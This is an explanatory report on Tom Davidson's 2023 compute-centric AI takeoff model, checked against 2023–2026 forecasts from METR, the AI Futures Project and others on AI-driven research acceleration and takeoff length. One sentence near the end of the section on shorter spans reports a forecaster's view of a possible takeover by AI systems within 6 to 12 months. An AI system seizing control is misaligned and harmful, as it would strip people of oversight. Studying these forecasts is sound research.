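# Checking the 2023 Compute-Centric Takeoff Model Against AI Developments from 2023 to 2026

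## What the 2023 model says and how it reaches three years

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the transition from AI that already has a large effect on the economy to AI that can do all the mental work people do. Takeoff speed is how long this transition takes. It matters because governments, companies and safety researchers could use this time to learn from powerful but still limited systems. A one-month takeoff would leave them almost no time to act on what they learned, while a fifty-year takeoff would feel more like the spread of earlier technologies.

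*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how many years would pass between the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point at which it could readily automate all of them. The median in its simulations was about three years. Tom Davidson, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), released a draft in January 2023 and the final version on 27 June. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote and ran the code for the simulation, called the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a public website where anyone can adjust the inputs and see how the result changes.

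The model produces two forecasts. The first is the date when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, which is 2043 in the median simulation. The second is the time between the 20% threshold and full automation ("the span"), which is three years. Because of how the model works, evidence that AI is running ahead of the date does not settle whether the span will be short or long.

### What counts as automating a task

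Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. A footnote in the copy of his summary on Open Philanthropy's old website gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement. Only the physical effort is excluded.

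Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the share of people's total 2020 earnings that came from doing it. "20% of cognitive tasks" therefore means tasks that earned a fifth of the pay. Fixing the weights at 2020 values keeps the measure constant, since automation tends to make a task cheaper and so shrink its share of the economy.

Under the model's definition, AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could make them within a year if they treated them as a priority. To readily *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI can readily automate email only when the world can run enough copies to write more than a billion emails of similar quality a day. This extra condition moves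 the results by less than a year, because the simulated world seldom runs short of computing power for AI it has already trained.

Davidson called the choice of 20% as the starting point fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so 20% of cognitive tasks were worth around $10 trillion a year and 1% about $500 billion. Estimates of the whole AI market at the time ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson concluded that AI could not yet readily automate even 1%.

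The span measures what AI could do if people wanted to deploy it and had a year's notice, and Davidson expected actual use to trail well behind. In his post on the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that the capability would take about three years, and that the economy would take about ten to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%. That guess assumes that AI systems do what their makers intend. He expected the lag because most new technologies spread slowly, workers and organisations who stand to lose would resist, and people would be cautious about handing over decisions. In AI research itself, he expected use to follow capability closely, because laboratories face few regulations when they use their own systems in-house.

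Davidson did not define the span by economic output or employment because, although both are easy to observe, they can lag far behind capability. He used the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, which tracks capability more directly. But he described his capability measures as mostly not measurable in any straightforward way, so any comparison with the real world has to use proxies.

Other writers have defined takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, measured it from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Davidson thought the more important uncertainty was about an earlier period, from AI that is very useful but below human level to AI that matches people in every area. He guessed that getting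 from there to systems that far surpass human professionals at practically everything would take less than a year.

### Effective compute and the core equation

The model extends Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting framework by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI and used that to forecast when someone would be able to do it. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Developers create a modern AI system in a training run, a long computation that may use trillions of trillions of FLOP. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable systems.

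Raw computation is only part of the story, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. Davidson put both on one scale. Effective compute is the physical computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, with the algorithms of 2020 as the baseline. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, then one FLOP today counts as ten. Physical computation in turn depends on the budget and on what a dollar buys, which gives the core equation:

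effective compute in the largest training run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The speed at which effective compute rises is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency plus that of FLOP per dollar plus that of spending. The span is then approximately a distance divided by a speed:

span ≈ effective compute gap ÷ growth of effective compute per year

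The effective compute gap is how many times more effective compute is needed for full automation than for the 20% threshold. Davidson measured it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a gap of 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30% a year, while FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%. In continuously compounded terms, these rates sum to 110% a year, and dividing by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) gives roughly 0.5 OOMs a year. At that rate, crossing 6 OOMs would take about 13 years.

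The equation makes the strong assumption that some amount of computation would have been enough to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms, given a few years to experiment, and that all later research only lowers that amount. It leaves out discoveries that open up abilities no amount of older training could have reached. It also leaves out training data and practice environments as inputs. Davidson listed both omissions as limitations. He thought that accounting for data could lengthen or shorten the span, depending on how quickly developers can produce more of it.

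Davidson allowed one exception to the rule that training compute determines what AI can do. A trained system often performs better when it has longer to think, for instance by writing many answers and submitting the best. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time anyone could afford the training run for full automation, a vast amount of computing power would be available for running AI. Davidson estimated that using it to give systems longer to think might cut the compute needed for that training run by 1 to 3 OOMs, which brought his best-guess date for full automation forward by about five years.

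### The distance: four orders of magnitude

Davidson's best guess was that 1e36 FLOP of effective compute would be enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task (the training requirement), and that 1e32 FLOP would be enough for the 20% threshold. This gap is 4 OOMs, but he considered anything from about 1 to about 8 plausible, based on what he called weak evidence from AI scaling and from brains. The model interpolates between the two points, so each increase in effective compute lets AI do some more tasks.

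The largest publicly known training run in July 2022 was PaLM, a Google language model, at about 3e24 FLOP. That was about 7.5 orders of magnitude short of the best-guess requirement for the 20% threshold, where the span begins. With the best-guess figures, the simulation reached full automation in 2044 after a span of about five years, which places the 20% threshold around 2039.

### Eight years if only people do the work

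The simplest of Davidson's three estimates leaves out any help from AI. It assumes companies train ever better systems but use them only for demonstrations, so effective compute grows through human investment alone.

He expected that investment to accelerate at what he called wake-up, when investors and governments realize how much AI could be worth. Annual investment in AI was then in the tens of billions of dollars, but he thought systems short of full automation could add tens of trillions a year to output. After wake-up, the main limit would be how fast the chip industry and the research field could expand, rather than money. The eight-year estimate assumes that wake-up has happened by the time AI reaches the 20% threshold.

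Spending on the largest training run can then grow in two ways. The world can buy more chips in total, and Davidson guessed that this total would double about every three years. He arrived at the figure by looking at the revenues of chip makers, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions output in the Second World War. Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. This second route is much faster, but it ends when the share reaches a ceiling, which he put at about 10% of the world's computing power. (His summary describes the share as tripling each year, but the growth rate given beside it, 72%, amounts to a doubling, and the doubling fits his totals better.)

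For hardware, Davidson fitted a standard economic model of research to past data. In that data, FLOP per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research. He assumed that annual research spending would grow at 17% after wake-up, up from around 5%. Cumulative spending responds slowly to this change, and its growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10%. FLOP per dollar therefore keeps doubling roughly every three years at first and speeds up only later.

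The model treats algorithms the same way, but with poorer data. The best measurement Davidson knew of came from OpenAI, which found that the compute needed for a fixed performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. He followed Cotra in assuming about half that rate of progress for the algorithms that matter here, on the argument that researchers get quick feedback on an established benchmark and would be less efficient at something nobody has done before. Algorithmic efficiency therefore doubles about every 2.5 years in the model, shortening to 2.2 after wake-up as more researchers join. Davidson called this conservative, since most measurements in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years. He noted that a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years sooner and also shorten the span.

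Together, these rates raise effective compute by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by about 0.4 once the share of the world's chips reaches its ceiling. Growth in that share covers roughly one of the four OOMs, and the other three take seven to eight years at 0.4 a year. Davidson rounded this to eight years, an average of 0.5 OOMs a year over the whole gap. Cotra's growth rates, which assume no wake-up, would have given 11 to 15 years for the same gap.

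If the gap were only 2 OOMs, raising the share could cover half of it and shorten the span to two or three years, but only if developers had not already used up the room to raise it. In 2022 that room was 3 to 4 OOMs, and Davidson expected 1 to 2 to be left by 2030. Large early training runs bring the 20% threshold closer, but they also use up some of the room that could have made progress after it faster. He noted that scaling up before AI becomes very capable is one sure way to prevent a sudden jump through scaling, but he stopped short of recommending it because it could also trigger wake-up and bring everything forward.

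### Five years once AI helps

The Full Takeoff Model replaces this simple division with a simulated economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its mathematical write-up, places it between Cotra's framework and the economic literature on automation, in particular a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. At each step, the program calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and uses it to determine which tasks AI can automate. It then simulates people and AI together producing goods, improving chips and improving algorithms, and repeats the process with the new values.

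Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens the span at first. With AI's help still switched off, it rises from eight years to about twelve in the best-guess scenario. The simulation includes the delay between designing a better chip and having factories that can make it, and it separates the yearly output of chips from the much larger stock already in use. It also assumes that each researcher contributes less when more work at the same time, so ten researchers working for ten years achieve more than a hundred working for one year.

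Letting AI do part of the work then cuts the twelve years to about five, through three feedback loops. Automating some of the work of designing algorithms makes algorithms improve faster, and the same is true of chips. Automating work in the wider economy raises output, part of which pays for larger training runs. All three loops raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks and strengthens the loops further. AI's effect multiplies that of human investment. If people double their research effort while AI doubles what each unit of effort achieves, total effort rises fourfold. Crossing 4 OOMs in five years means that effective compute grows more than sixfold a year on average, with slower growth at the beginning and much faster growth at the end.

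The saving is a factor of about 2.5, and a short calculation in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy copy helps explain it. Let x be the share of the work still left to people, falling from 1 to 0, and let progress run at a speed of 1/x, so that it has doubled when half the work is automated. Going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 takes 0.8 units of time at a constant speed of 1, but 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, at a speed of 1/x, which is 2.5 times faster. This calculation leaves out the simulation's detail, and the agreement between the two may be partly luck, but it shows that the result depends mainly on the idea that research speeds up as AI takes over more of it.

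Several things hold the acceleration back. Work that AI cannot yet do limits the value of the work it can do. Better algorithms require experiments, which need computing power no matter how many AI researchers plan them, and chip research requires equipment. Davidson included these constraints and described his figures for some of them as wild guesses. But he also assumed that research on algorithms and chips is somewhat easier to automate than the average job. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may have automated, say, 40% of those in AI research, so progress is already faster than people alone could manage when the span begins.

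### Three years in the median simulation

The model gives five years when every input is set to Davidson's best guess. He was unsure of nearly all the inputs, so Epoch AI also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Epoch AI did 10,000 runs, drawing each parameter from between a "conservative" and an "aggressive" value. The median span was 2.9 years.

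Random draws around the best guess give a shorter median span than the best guess itself, partly because some combinations of values are impossible. Suppose full automation needed only 1e29 FLOP and the gap were 8 OOMs. AI at 1e21 FLOP could then readily automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, yet much larger systems existed in 2022 and could not. The procedure therefore redrew any set of values under which AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed wide gaps more often than narrow ones, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median span to about four years. The median drops by another year, to three, because in some runs AI research is much easier to automate than other work, so AI gives more help from the start.

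A tenth of the simulations crossed the gap in 0.8 years or less, typically because it was small and developers could still shift a much larger share of the world's chips to one training run. The 90th percentile is 12.5 years in the results table but 11 in Davidson's text. All these figures exclude simulations that had not reached full automation by 2100.

| Percentile | Simulated span, all cognitive tasks (years) | Simulated span, AI research tasks only (years) | Davidson's own view, all cognitive tasks (years) | Davidson's own view, AI research tasks only (years) |
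|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The columns for AI research, which cover work on algorithms and chips, show longer periods because those periods start earlier. If research is easier to automate than the economy as a whole, AI reaches 20% of research tasks before it reaches 20% of the economy. At that point, AI is still giving little help and progress is comparatively slow. By the time the period for the whole economy starts, automated research is already speeding up progress. Measurements of how far AI has taken over research are therefore comparable to the median of 4.3 or 5 years, not the better-known three.

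Davidson adjusted the simulated probabilities by eye to get his own. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a span under a year, mostly because progress might come in a jump that a smooth model cannot represent. Otherwise he lengthened the spans by about 30%, to allow for delays in putting AI to work in research and for tasks such as gathering data. Together, the two corrections leave the median at three years but widen the spread. He described these numbers as still very much in flux.

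In the simulations, most of the acceleration comes late. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for algorithmic efficiency is 2.9 years. Five years before, it is 2.4 years, a change few people would notice. Two years before, it is 1.2 years, and one year before, it is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The doubling time for world output follows a similar path, falling from 21 years to 8.4, then 2.4 and 0.7, though Davidson warned that these output figures are too fast because the model has no deployment delays. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI's contribution to better chips and algorithms becomes significant compared with that of growing human investment only when AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks, or somewhat more when bottlenecks are included. AI's own work should therefore cause little acceleration before the 20% threshold, and finding little would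 not count against the model.

### How the date and the span are connected

The training requirement for full automation had the most influence of any input on the span, followed by the size of the gap. These two inputs affect the date and the span differently.

If full automation is easier than Davidson thought, it comes sooner and the span is shorter. A lower training requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, and AI reaches the threshold while developers can still increase the share of the world's chips used in one training run. Davidson reran the Monte Carlo with a much lower requirement and got a shorter median span.

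Lowering the 20% threshold while holding the requirement for full automation fixed widens the gap and lengthens the span. It also brings full automation forward, because useful AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up research. Conversely, in Davidson's experiments with the model, raising the threshold enough to shorten the span by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

When AI starts to do valuable work sooner than the model projected, everything may be easier than expected, in which case the rest will follow quickly. Or the first fifth of the work may have been much easier than the remainder, in which case the rest will take a long time. The date when partial automation arrives is consistent with both explanations. They are easier to tell apart with evidence about how fast effective compute is growing and how much harder the remaining tasks are.

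### The assumptions open to checking

No one can observe the training requirement or the gap until the passage is over. Several other parts of the model can be checked against measurements sooner, including the rates of progress in algorithms and chips and the cost of the largest training run. PaLM cost about $10 million to train, and Davidson's median guess for the largest run of 2030 was $4 billion, a 400-fold increase that matched Cotra's projection. He based both figures on the price of renting chips and thought a large AI company might pay only about $1 billion for the computation in the 2030 run, so they may not be directly comparable with reported costs.

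In the simulation, wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which corresponds to about $3 trillion a year. (A footnote in the Open Philanthropy copy contradicts the main text and gives 3%.) Davidson called his assumptions about investment "hacky", because the model contains no investors who weigh costs against returns. Investment just grows more slowly before wake-up and faster after it. The model calculates the date of full automation, which varies widely across simulations. A tenth of them reached full automation before 2030, and a fifth had not reached it by 2070.

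| Quantity | Figure in the 2023 model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years | Assumption, about half the rate measured on ImageNet |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years, faster long after wake-up | Estimate from past chip research |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2030 | About $4 billion at rental prices | Median guess |
| Wake-up | AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks | Assumption |
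| Full automation | 2043 | Median of the simulations |

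## Three readings of the record since 2023

No one can measure the time between 20% automation and full automation until AI has reached both. By December 2026 AI had not reached full automation, and the 20% threshold is hard to date because it depends on what AI can do, not on how much people use it. Developments since 2023 give direct evidence about the model's inputs, such as spending and algorithmic progress, and some evidence about when the span began, but its length can only be inferred.

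Elapsed time does set a minimum for the span. If AI crossed the 20% threshold at the start of 2025, the span had already lasted almost two years by December 2026 and could not turn out to be shorter than that. People who agree on when the span will end can still disagree about its length, because they may date its start differently. If AI becomes able to do all cognitive work at the end of 2027, a start at the beginning of 2025 gives a span of three years, while a start at the end of 2026 gives a span of one year.

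Much of the recent argument depends on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it unusually deep access. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Outside forecasters are therefore relying heavily on METR's judgement.

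### Translating the milestones

Most forecasts since 2023 do not use Davidson's endpoints. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts different milestones, which it set out in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and refined in later updates.

| Milestone | Definition | Nearest point in the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Most of the coding within AI research; no fixed share of all cognitive tasks |
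| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Close to 100% of research on algorithms, but not necessarily on chips |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Close to full automation |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the distance between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Beyond full automation |

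The automated coder is a poor marker for the start of the span. Software work accounted for far less than 20% of global pay in 2020, so an AI that could write all code but do nothing else would fall short of the 20% threshold. In practice, a system that could replace all of a lab's coders could probably do much other office work too, so it would more likely arrive after the threshold than before it.

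TED-AI is similar to full automation as Davidson defined it. It is a harder standard in one respect, because TED-AI has to match top experts, while Davidson required only that replacing people be profitable. But TED-AI could exist before the world had enough chips to run it in place of every worker. This makes little difference in the 2023 model.

A forecast of the time from automated coder to TED-AI therefore probably covers only the later part of the span, when AI is doing much of the research and progress is fastest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimates this period at 1.5 years if development goes at full speed. If AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks 1.5 years before it could replace a laboratory's programmers, the whole span would be three years, which is Davidson's median. Forecasts that run to superintelligence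 also include time after the span ends.

### The case that about three years still fits

Davidson's own 2023 distribution is the fullest statement of this reading. It was wide, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years. If the span began at the start of 2025, that range would allow full automation at almost any time up to 2045. Very little that could have happened by now would have contradicted the distribution, so its consistency with events so far is weak support for it.

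The mechanisms offer better support. If METR is right, the acceleration from automated research that Davidson modelled is now under way. In the model, there is little acceleration of this kind until AI has automated about a quarter of cognitive tasks. Its presence now would suggest that AI has either already crossed the 20% threshold or automated research much further ahead of other work than Davidson assumed.

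A doubled pace of progress can also be located on the model's curve. Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors framework the model extends, now works at METR but took no part in its assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that growth in training compute supplies part of the progress, so doubling the total through software alone requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of two to three. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time for algorithmic efficiency was 2.9 years a decade before full automation and 1.2 years when full automation was two years away. This speed-up of about 2.4 times is within Cotra's range.

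Taken literally, this puts late 2026 about one year after the 20% threshold and about two years before full automation, a span of roughly three years ending around late 2028. The estimate is loose, since full automation would be closer to four years away at the low end of METR's range and a little over a year and a half away at the high end. The medians at different dates also come from different simulated futures, so they do not trace a single path. Still, the model would produce about this much acceleration partway through a three-year span.

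This reading is harder to defend because some of the model's inputs have changed. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model with the newer data moves its median date for human-level AI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth also shortens the takeoff, so updating only the growth rates should bring the median length below three years. It stays at three only if the remaining gap is wider than Davidson guessed or the final acceleration is weaker.

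Davidson has not concluded from the new evidence that the old median still holds. His November 2026 post on the METR assessment discusses how close automated research is and whether it will lead to accelerating progress, but gives no new figure for the span.

### The case for a shorter span

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. The group's later forecasts use a three-stage model. In the first stage, AI takes over coding. In the second, it improves at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The third begins once AI surpasses the best human researchers at this too, and it then improves itself without needing them.

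Taste matters so much in this model because experiments use computing power, which is limited. Faster coding soon stops helping when no chips are free to run the code, but better taste gets more out of every experiment. This leads to runaway progress only if taste improves quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the median case in December 2025, it did not. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings kept getting faster.

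The AI Futures Project also left AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy out of its model, although Davidson's model includes all three. Model runs by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 43% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years, which he raised to 60% partly because of these omissions. Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff than Lifland, and the AI Futures Project traces most of the difference to how quickly each expects AI's research taste to improve.

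| Forecast made | When AI reaches each milestone | How long takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Automated coder to superintelligence: 30% chance of under one year, 60% of under three (Lifland) |
| February 2026 | Automated coder: 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) | Automated coder to superintelligence: median about one year (Kokotajlo), about two (Lifland) |
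| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland); TED-AI also about 1.5 years sooner | Little change implied |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Model somewhat slower |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027; TED-AI before 2028: 35–65% chance | Often under a year from superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI, by implication |

The February figures come from the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, taking two years instead of the scenario's one.

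In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for the automated coder and TED-AI earlier by similar amounts, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The group therefore expected AI sooner but not a shorter takeoff, since the interval between the two milestones hardly changed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) accounted for the time it takes to retrain a model before new algorithms take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

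In the November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive set of forecasts. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If both arrive in the same year, most of the progress from automating AI research to automating everything would take months.

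They kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May as well gave a later date, because it implied that AI's contribution was growing less steeply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A drawback of keeping only runs that the model had treated as very unlikely is that it favours settings that produce a large early acceleration, whether or not they match for the right reason. Many of those settings also produce a fast takeoff afterwards.

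A short takeoff need not come early. Short takeoffs tend to come early in both Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo doubted the connection. He argued that if human-level AI came late, so much computing power would have accumulated by then that takeoff might be extremely fast. He also expected 2026 to bring little evidence about takeoff speed, and thought that "disputes about the proper way to model takeoff" mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

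Other forecasters updated in the same direction by different amounts. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reported that Paul Christiano, long a leading defender of a gradual takeoff, now sees AI on course for very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months.

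### Davidson's later work on software

Davidson now works at Forethought, a research organisation, where he has studied a narrower feedback loop than the three in his 2023 model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether AI could keep accelerating by improving its own software, without more chips. The answer depends on the returns to software research. Once AI has fully automated that research, each doubling of AI's capabilities takes less time than the last if the returns are above one, and more time if they are below one. Two possible obstacles are that finding better algorithms may require ever more computing power, and that training each new system takes time.

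This kind of loop could greatly shorten the last part of the span. Chip factories take years to build, but a laboratory can use new software on its existing machines as soon as it has retrained its models. If AI finished automating research while many other tasks remained, accelerating software progress might close the rest of the gap before new hardware made much difference.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), published on 18 November, Davidson called the METR evidence a strong reason to expect automated research sooner and a moderate reason to expect runaway progress afterwards. He divided the feedback loop into three steps:

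1. *Better AI provides more research labour.* He now thinks this step is much stronger than he used to, because the amount of research labour grew quickly while AI capabilities advanced by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.
2. *More labour increases total research effort.* He moved only slightly here. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute, but a shortage of computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.
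3. *More research effort produces better AI.* Part of the recent acceleration came from progress simply being easier than before, which suggests that this step is somewhat stronger than he had thought.

Davidson points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that research effort yields more progress than expected, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up. Either explanation, AI's contribution or higher returns to research, strengthens some part of the loop. Davidson still found the evidence far from overwhelming, wrote that "it could still go either way", and described himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

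In the first version of the post, six days earlier, he wrote that the METR result ruled out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. On those views, extra research labour makes little difference unless the growth of computing power accelerates too. In the later version, he says only that the result counts against the most extreme of these views. He also estimated in the first version that, even without runaway acceleration, automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster.

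### The case for a longer span

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer the most direct alternative to the short-timeline forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

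Slow organisational change delays the economic effect of AI, but that delay is compatible with a short span, and Davidson expected both. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, however, concerns capability and could lengthen the span. Much cognitive work cannot be checked against a known answer, so fast progress in mathematics and programming might be weak evidence of how soon AI can do the rest.

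In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong writer ronbodkin (2026) applies this idea to AI research with a model that splits research taste into two skills. One is predicting which results from small experiments will hold up in larger ones, which AI can practise because the larger experiments supply the answers. The other is judging whether a measurement reflects what the researchers want, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at the first skill as quickly as in the AI Futures Model but at the second only a sixth as fast, ronbodkin's model projects that TED-AI will arrive in February 2029. If both skills improve at the faster rate, the projected date is June 2027.

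Slowing one essential skill by a factor of six therefore causes a delay of 20 months. A delay of this size would hardly produce a long span, since February 2029 is just over three years after a threshold at the end of 2025. Arguments for a much longer span must rest on an obstacle that faster research cannot easily remove.

Data may be one constraint. ronbodkin quotes the writer Tom Reed, who argues that in most fields other than coding, the data needed for superintelligence will "only become available through deployment of AI models throughout the economy." If so, slow adoption would limit AI's capabilities as well as its economic effect. AI could not learn the remaining jobs until organisations let it attempt them, and a ten-year deployment could stretch the span towards ten years.

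In December 2025, Kokotajlo named learning on the job and learning from little data as the two most plausible limits of current methods. But he doubted that AI needed to overcome either before it could speed up AI research, and he expected faster research to help overcome them. He also thought a company might compensate by pooling what all its deployed agents learned. His reply is strongest for skills that AI can practise in software, and weaker where the only good test of a decision is its results months later in a hospital or a business.

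Sceptics of self-improving AI, including the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had made their case before the METR assessment. Some forecasts that look much longer than Davidson's measure something else. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguish technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69 years between these dates do not estimate Davidson's span, because AI that outperforms humans at every task has already reached the end of that span. According to Sarma and colleagues, the later milestone also requires economic deployment, and even framing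 the same milestone differently in a survey can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

The definition of "readily automate" sets the boundary between capability and deployment. If a hospital could reorganise around AI within a year but prefers to wait ten, AI can already readily automate the work, and the delay does not lengthen the span. Some organisational obstacles do count, however. If the redesign would take the hospital three years even as a priority, AI cannot yet readily automate the work.

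Deliberate restraint could also lengthen the span. The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Gan considers rules that could lengthen the 18-month passage from automated coder to TED-AI by up to 12 months, to 30. Such a delay would not show that the technical forecast was wrong.

### Where the readings part

The most measurable disagreement is over how fast effective compute is growing. Crossing Davidson's best-guess gap of 4 OOMs in three years requires average growth of 1.3 OOMs a year. If growth is already near that rate before most of the acceleration has happened, a gap of that size would take less than three years to cross. If growth is well below that rate, crossing the gap in three years would require a large acceleration that is still to come.

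Whether and when AI crossed the 20% threshold matters just as much. Even the AI Futures Project's dates are compatible with a span of about three years if AI crossed it early, but they imply a very short span if the crossing was recent. AI revenue and tests on paid work can help date the crossing, but revenue depends on adoption, and a test covers only the tasks in it.

Forecasters also disagree about AI research. Laboratories may hand most of their coding to AI, but experiments or human judgement may still limit their progress. The shorter reading requires automation to also make capabilities improve faster, and to keep doing so as good ideas become harder to find and computing power runs short.

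The width of the remaining gap is the hardest factor to measure and could matter more than the rest. At 1.3 OOMs a year, closing a gap of 2 OOMs would take about 18 months, and closing a gap of 8 would take about six years. Rapid progress on tasks that are easy to check is consistent with either width, so the best evidence will be whether AI is improving at hard-to-check work as fast as it has at code.

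## Spending on AI and the size of the largest training runs

For the physical part of his core equation, Davidson made four forecasts about money and chips.

| Input | Forecast in the 2023 model | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run, 2022 to 2030 | From about $10 million to about $4 billion | 2.1-fold |
| World spending on computing, after wake-up | Doubles about every three years | 1.25-fold |
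| One run's share of world computing, after wake-up | Rises until it reaches about 10% | Two- to threefold |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles about every three years | 1.25-fold |

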